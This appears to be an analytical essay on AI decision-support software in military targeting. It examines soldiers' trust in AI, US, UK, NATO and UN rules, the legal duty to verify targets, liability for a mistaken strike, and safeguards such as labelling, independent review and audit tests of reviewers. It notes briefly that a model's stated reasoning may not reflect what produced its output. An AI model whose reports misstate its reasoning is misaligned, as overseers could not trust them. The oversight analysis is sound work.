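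Lushenko and Sparrow's *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024) examines the common assumption that junior personnel will trust AI. On the podcast, Lushenko said they had found that cadets can be trained to trust and support minotaur warfare about as much as they already trust AI for strategic decisions. Sparrow added that people who grow up with a technology may become less critical of it than they should be. He argued that senior officers should understand cadets' attitudes but need not defer to them.

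These findings count against the argument that officers hide the software to avoid resistance from subordinates, which assumes that subordinates trust AI less than their officers do. If today's lieutenants and pilots resemble the cadets, telling them that software had proposed a target might reassure them, even if the system had a poor record. Enlisted soldiers and serving pilots may think differently, and neither group took part in these experiments. Cadets' stated trust also does not show how they would respond to bad advice, and the West Point cadets who identified aircraft mostly resisted such advice.

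### Distrust, doubt and refusal

None of these surveys asked troops whether they would carry out an order that came from an AI system, either directly or through an officer. They usually asked about acceptability or trust. *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, for example, covers surveys in 2023 and 2025 of how acceptable students on the Finnish General Staff Officer Course found military uses of AI.

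Trust in AI is a poor guide to whether soldiers will refuse an order, because a soldier can distrust the software and still believe a particular order is right. A pilot who thinks little of targeting software may carry out a strike because she trusts the commander who approved it. Another pilot may admire the software but doubt her order because she sees children at the target. She may still carry it out, since refusing a lawful order can lead to a court martial.

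An officer who doesn't tell crews that software proposed a target can prevent only the doubts and refusals that this information would have added. As an invented example, if 100 pilots learned that software had proposed their targets, 60 might distrust such software, 15 might doubt the target they received, and 5 might refuse to attack it. If nobody had mentioned the software, 10 might have doubted the target and 3 might have refused. The officer's silence would then prevent 5 doubts and 2 refusals, although a survey of attitudes would have found 60 pilots who distrust AI.

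Stated intentions are also uncertain evidence of conduct. UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders* quotes a column by Charli Carpenter, who directs the Human Security Lab, in which she calls whether troops would actually disobey a "murkier question" than whether they recognise the duty. Refusing is easier in a survey, with no superior in the room and no crew waiting. Some respondents may instead have falsely claimed that they would obey, because they doubted that their answers were anonymous. But I would trust a promise to obey more than a promise to refuse, since the pressures on the day mostly favour obedience. I doubt that many of the people who pressed every button in the repeat of Milgram's experiment would have predicted that they would.

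Comparisons between randomly chosen groups are more reliable than the percentages. If troops who answered the nuclear question first and those who answered it later exaggerated their willingness to refuse by the same amount, the gap between them would still show that the prompt had an effect. The effect on conduct could be much smaller, with perhaps 7 per cent actually refusing without the prompt and 10 per cent with it.

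Troops can also resist without refusing outright. Those in the 2025 poll said they might confront their superiors, ask questions, create diversions, leave without permission or become "violently ill". Eva Whitehead, a criminologist who studied real cases of disobedience, found that when some troops disobey, even indirectly, others find the courage to do the same, and that open refusal is the most effective. A pilot who reports sick avoids bombing a house herself, but the house stays on the target list and another crew will get the order. If she asks aloud how anyone knows the house holds rockets, the next crew may hear the question too.

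## What military rules and law require

Published rules on military AI mostly set duties for the people who build, approve or operate a system. They rarely entitle a pilot to be told how anyone knows that a house holds rockets. The law of war covers both the officer who approves a strike and the crew who carry it out, but under that law the origin of the target matters only insofar as it affected what each of them knew.

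### Directive 3000.09 and the software it leaves out

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. Developers must design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that people who authorise, direct or operate such weapons must also do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The directive doesn't fix how much judgement is appropriate, so an officer who approves a target in ten seconds and one who takes an hour could both claim to comply.

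A larger gap is that the directive covers weapons and therefore misses decision-support systems, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*. They think policymakers have neglected such software on the assumption that it leaves human judgement intact. In their example, an officer still decides, but only among choices that the software has shaped. An analyst picks a target from a ranked list and asks for strike options. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for new options that use only aircraft already nearby, and the software offers a bomb with a larger blast.

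The directive draws an odd boundary. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes systems that point out potential targets to an operator. A missile battery whose own computer does this falls under the directive, but headquarters software that points out potential targets to an officer does not. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that links detection to attack as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends a more modest change, tightening the existing definitions.

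Extending the directive would bring decision-support software under its requirements for testing and for screens that trained operators can understand. That change alone would not inform a crew that software had recommended an order. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more specific duties: one named person accountable for each engagement, careful human review of every AI-generated target at each stage, logs and readable records of the software's reasoning, and the legal review that a new weapon gets. The logs would preserve a record of the software's part in a strike for investigators, but the memo doesn't propose telling the people who carry out the order about it.

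The directive is also due to be updated. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise it and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS. The memorandum keeps commanders at every level personally accountable and requires that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026). The deadline passed in early September, and IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays Washington Post reporting, indicates that the Pentagon had not released a revision by late that month, leaving the 2023 text as the latest public version.

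The Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but has not published it, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The new edition reportedly says that humans initiate actions in current practice, and it envisages systems in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the same report, says the edition also cautions forces against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. The public can read only the 2018 edition, which includes target folders and validation boards, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new one requires staff to record that software nominated a target.

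### Whether anyone must record the machine's part

The Pentagon already has a provenance rule for code. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since September 2026 the Pentagon's software teams must treat AI-generated code as unverified and have a human approve AI changes to safety-critical functions. They must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used. If a similar rule covered targets, a target folder would include the name of the model that nominated a house, and the nomination would count as unverified until a person had checked it. Programmers work under such a rule partly because code is easy to store and inspect later, but target folders are also electronic files and could be stored and inspected in the same way.

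The closest American rule for intelligence was in the Biden administration's October 2024 framework for AI in national security. It barred agencies from issuing reports based solely on AI output unless a warning made this clear to readers. Such a warning would have helped the Israeli commanders whose daily reports mixed human and machine findings. But "solely" is a weak test, because an analyst who glanced at the output could argue that the report was no longer based on AI alone. NSPM-11 has ordered a new governance policy for AI in national security systems, so the rule may not last.

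Existing guidance doesn't always reach the people it is for. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials who were each building an AI weapon or tool for the Pentagon. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of them said their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage. The principles come from a memo rather than a binding instruction, and the office that teaches them had filled three of its ten posts.

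### British, NATO and international rules

Britain's policy has a wider scope. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, governs the ministry's use of AI generally, so it covers a program that nominates houses as targets even if the program doesn't control a weapon. Its principles are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability. *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022), an earlier summary by the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, explains two that are relevant here. Defence must clearly establish human responsibility for AI systems and define how people control them, and "relevant individuals" must appropriately understand the systems and their outputs.

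The policy's reach depends largely on who counts as relevant. The analyst who reads the score surely does, and the commander who approves the strike should. A crew that receives an address might count, because it acts on the output, or might not, because it never uses the system. If a British officer read "relevant" to include crews, the policy would come close to requiring the officer to tell them about the AI's role. NATO's principles are looser still. According to The Cove, an Australian Army professional site, they call for appropriate levels of judgement and care and for clear human responsibility.

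The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* is a non-binding text that the United States launched in 2023. *What is Human in Judgment?* reports that nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. Provision G asks states to train personnel who "use or approve the use" of military AI to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. That covers the analyst and the approving officer. It doesn't obviously cover a pilot who flies an ordinary aircraft to an address that software picked, although she also has to judge how far to trust the result. The provision also doesn't require the officer to do anything in a particular case, so an officer could complete the training and still approve forty targets without reading them.

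Negotiators at the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons went somewhat further for a time. Under a May 2025 draft, states would have to take measures to detect, correct or mitigate automation bias as far as possible. Later drafts required humans to review AI-selected targets and required decisions to be traceable, but the United States and Russia forced the removal of those safeguards, according to a Washington Post account relayed by IANS. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) reports that a review conference in November 2026 agreed only to continue work for two more years. Because the talks concern autonomous weapons, even a binding treaty would probably not apply to a strike on a house that software recommended and an officer approved.

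### The duty to verify a target

The clearest duty on the approving officer comes from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. People who plan or decide on an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is not civilian, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States and Israel have not joined the treaty, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regards the duty as customary law, which binds all states. Britain interprets "feasible" as practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. The article sets no minimum time or number of sources for verifying a target.

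Dorsey and Bo examine AI in targeting in light of the duty to do everything feasible to verify targets. They argue that decision-support systems can limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions, because speed, system error and cognitive bias distort oversight. The reported check that Lavender's targets were male illustrates the concern, because a target's sex is hardly any evidence that he is a fighter. If nobody else in the chain examined whether he was a fighter, it is hard to see how the army did everything feasible to find out.

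The best defence of a brief approval is that several people share the work of verifying a target. If an analyst spent three hours on a house yesterday and the commander approves the strike in ten seconds today, the commander is relying on the analyst's check, much as the IDF's stated procedure intends. The law does not require the officer who signs to repeat that check. The length of the approval is therefore weak evidence of whether the target was verified, and investigators would have to find out whether anyone in the chain looked at evidence that could have ruled out the house as a target.

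People who accept all this can still disagree about what limits feasibility. Suppose a commander orders 500 strikes a day and has ten reviewers working twelve-hour shifts, which allows at most about 14 minutes per target. Some people would take the pace as given and ask whether the reviewers used their 14 minutes well. Others would say that the commander chose the pace, and that a list of 100 would have allowed 72 minutes each. I find the second view more convincing for a house, which will still be there tomorrow, and much less convincing for a launcher that is about to fire.

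A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war-crimes tribunal called the duty to take precautions high but not absolute. It held that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence, but that a few failures did not necessarily show the precautions were inadequate if they had worked in a very high percentage of cases. A defender of targeting software could use that reasoning to ask courts to judge the whole system by its record. But the reported 90 per cent accuracy for Lavender came from one early sample, which is too little to serve as that record, and an error rate of one in ten is high when each error means a bombed home.

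*What is Human in Judgment?* suggests that the early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had accepted. If so, the more important legal decision was setting the threshold, because it fixed in advance how much doubt the army would tolerate. The protocol presumes a house to be civilian in case of doubt, but does not express doubt as a percentage. Officers can follow the threshold and still attack people the law protects.

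### What a subordinate may presume

Under the US Manual for Courts-Martial, a court may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and a subordinate who disobeys does so at their own risk. The inference doesn't extend to a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. Under the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, subordinates need not screen orders for doubtful points of legality, and may presume an order is lawful unless they have specific knowledge that it isn't.

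Soldiers must refuse a manifestly unlawful order. An Israeli court gave the best-known description of one after border police at Kafr Qasim in 1956 shot dead Arab villagers who were coming home from work, unaware of a curfew. The judge wrote that such an order has something like a black flag flying over it. Its illegality must be obvious to an ordinary soldier, not only to a lawyer.

Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, excuses soldiers who commit a crime under orders only if they were legally obliged to obey the order, they did not know it was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so in practice the defence is available only for war crimes. The United States and Israel are not parties to the statute, but the court can try their nationals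 for crimes committed on a member's territory.

These rules don't require a superior to explain an order or name its source. The presumption of lawfulness exists so that subordinates can act without such explanations.

### A strike on the wrong house

Suppose software rates a house as 80 per cent likely to be a rocket store. An analyst confirms the assessment without opening the images, and a commander approves the strike in half a minute. The order describes the target as a weapons store, and the crew bombs it. The strike kills a family of six, and there were no rockets in the house.

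The commander has probably not committed the war crime of attacking civilians, which requires intent. He believed that the house held rockets, and under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, a mistake of fact excludes responsibility if it removes the required intent. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness as enough in the trial of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the siege of Sarajevo, and a court that followed it might convict an officer who knew that he was approving a recommendation without checking it. The Rome Statute appears to require more than recklessness.

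The officer and the analyst may still have breached the duty to verify. The officer's state is responsible for any breach, and he could face discipline for neglecting his duty. Something similar happened after an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed at least 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, on the ground that nobody involved had known the building was a hospital.

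The commander can't pass the blame to the software, but what he knew about it affects whether his mistake was reasonable. If his training had warned him that the system confuses bakeries with weapons stores, it is harder to excuse him for approving its recommendation without looking at the photographs. If the report he received didn't mention the software, and he thought an experienced analyst had found the house, he has a better excuse, which can weaken the case against him.

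The crew received an ordinary order from someone entitled to give it, and believed that the target was military. They therefore lacked the intent for a war crime and would not even need Article 33. In 1999 NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the Central Intelligence Agency had mistaken it for a Yugoslav arms agency. The committee that advised the tribunal's prosecutor thought that the aircrew should not be held responsible for being given the wrong target. It also thought it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because another agency had given them the wrong information. If the wrong information came from software instead, a similar argument could clear everyone in the chain except whoever should have checked it.

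Telling the crew that software had nominated the house would change little by itself. Using such software is lawful and would not make the order manifestly unlawful. A general error rate of 10 per cent would not count as specific knowledge about this house. The crew could ask for confirmation, which does not count as refusal, but they would have to obey if the commander repeated the order.

That changes if the crew sees something that casts doubt on the target, such as the bakery's van in the earlier worked example. A crew that believed someone had carefully reviewed the target could reasonably continue, perhaps after a radio call. But if the crew knew nobody had checked, the odds of a wrong target would be slightly better than even, and it would be much harder to deny that the crew had a duty to suspend the attack.

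The law also gives crews a reason not to ask about an order. Article 33 protects a crew only if, among other conditions, it did not know the order was unlawful, so a crew that learns more has less protection. An officer might think it kind to stay silent and keep the responsibility himself, but this does not help the family in the house unless he has looked at the photographs.

### Marking the source

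Marking each machine-nominated target as such would address the double counting and untraceable shared errors that occur when people don't know a target's source. The software should add the mark itself, before anyone writes a report.

Marking can also make troops reject good advice. In the worked example, the careful officer issues 920 orders, of which 20 are wrong. If a mark led crews and commanders to turn down a fifth of them without being able to tell which were wrong, they would stop 4 wrong strikes and 180 right ones. If the officer had checked nothing, the same rate of refusal would stop 20 wrong strikes and again 180 right ones. Anyone who thinks the force attacks too much might accept that loss, but a smaller target list would reduce the attacks without weakening the trust that a careful review has earned.

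A label that also described how the recommendation was checked would probably reduce approval less, since in the Israeli experiments fuller information about the target removed the gap in approval between AI and human sources. It would take longer to write, and armies would also have to decide what to leave unlabeled. Software filters so much intelligence that a label for any AI involvement would soon appear on nearly everything, and readers would ignore it.

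### Requiring written reasons

An officer who must write down why a house is a target has to find reasons to record, which makes it harder to approve a recommendation without examining it. Writing the reasons down before the strike also avoids relying on memory afterward. Pilots in Mosier, Skitka and Heers's simulator study later remembered cues that had never appeared. Three minutes of writing for each of 1,000 recommendations would take 50 hours, a modest amount of work for a headquarters.

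Officers can easily get around a requirement to give written reasons by pasting the same sentence into every form, or by letting the software draft the reasons, which then merely repeat the recommendation. Rosen and Anderson-Samways's readable reasoning records have a similar weakness, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its output. A form that required one fact the software had not supplied would be harder to fill in by rote.

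A requirement to give reasons can also skew decisions if it applies to only one answer. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that a September 2026 Pentagon memo on counter-drone equipment requires officials who reject a request to sign an explanation and send it to a task force. The memo is meant to speed up the supply of defensive equipment, and the rule may be sensible there. If it applied to strikes, rejecting a target would take more work than approving one, and a tired officer with forty targets waiting would reject fewer.

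### An independent second review

A second reviewer can catch mistakes that a conscientious first reviewer misses. If a careful officer misses 20 wrong orders and a colleague working separately catches 80 per cent of them, 4 remain, but all 20 remain if the colleague uses the same screen and overlooks the same things. Working separately also matters when the software makes errors that its usual reviewers tend to accept. The colleague would need other sources and should not see the first officer's verdict, because in Skitka and colleagues' study two-person crews followed wrong automated directions as often as people working alone.

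A second review would require roughly another team of reviewers, with access to intelligence that may be scarce. Rosen and Anderson-Samways's careful review at every stage would take more time. With four stages of 15 minutes each, 1,000 targets would take 1,000 hours instead of 250. Each reviewer might also be less careful, knowing that three others will look. An army could instead reserve the second review for targets such as inhabited houses, where a mistake kills civilians, and accept one check on a launcher in an open field.

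### A minimum review time

A rule that sets a minimum time for approving a target, such as ten minutes, addresses pressure from superiors but can't ensure that officers examine the photographs. It should apply only to approvals, because an officer who has already seen a reason to refuse needs no more time.

A ten-minute minimum review would mainly limit the number of targets approved. An officer on a twelve-hour shift could approve at most 72, so a headquarters that wanted 1,000 approvals a day would need 14 officers doing nothing else. A direct limit on approvals per reviewer would have the same effect without forcing anyone to spend ten minutes on an obvious case. Either rule would endanger a crew facing an incoming missile, so commanders would need an exemption for urgent threats, which they would probably be tempted to overuse.

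### Logging rejection rates

Logs address a different failure, that senior commanders don't know whether their officers are checking recommendations. A raw rejection rate can mislead them. The careful officer in the worked example rejects 8 per cent of recommendations, while an officer who rejected 10 per cent at random would look stricter but catch only a tenth of the errors.

Planting false recommendations among the real ones distinguishes a careful officer from one who rejects at random. Out of 20 planted, the careful officer should catch about 16, the random one about 2 and an officer who approves everything none. The 20 add only 2 per cent to a workload of 1,000. But staff must remove every planted target before it can become an order, and one slip would mean a strike on a house the army knew to be innocent. Running the test on an exercise copy of the system avoids this risk, though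 officers who know it is an exercise may check more carefully than usual.

Any published target for rejections would distort the log. Officers who must reject at least 5 per cent of recommendations will do so whether or not that many are wrong, and those whose superiors treat rejections as obstruction will reject none. Commanders could keep individual scores out of promotion decisions and use them to adjust workloads instead. They would then have to accept a written record that their headquarters approves wrong targets at a known rate, and prosecutors and journalists would want to see it.
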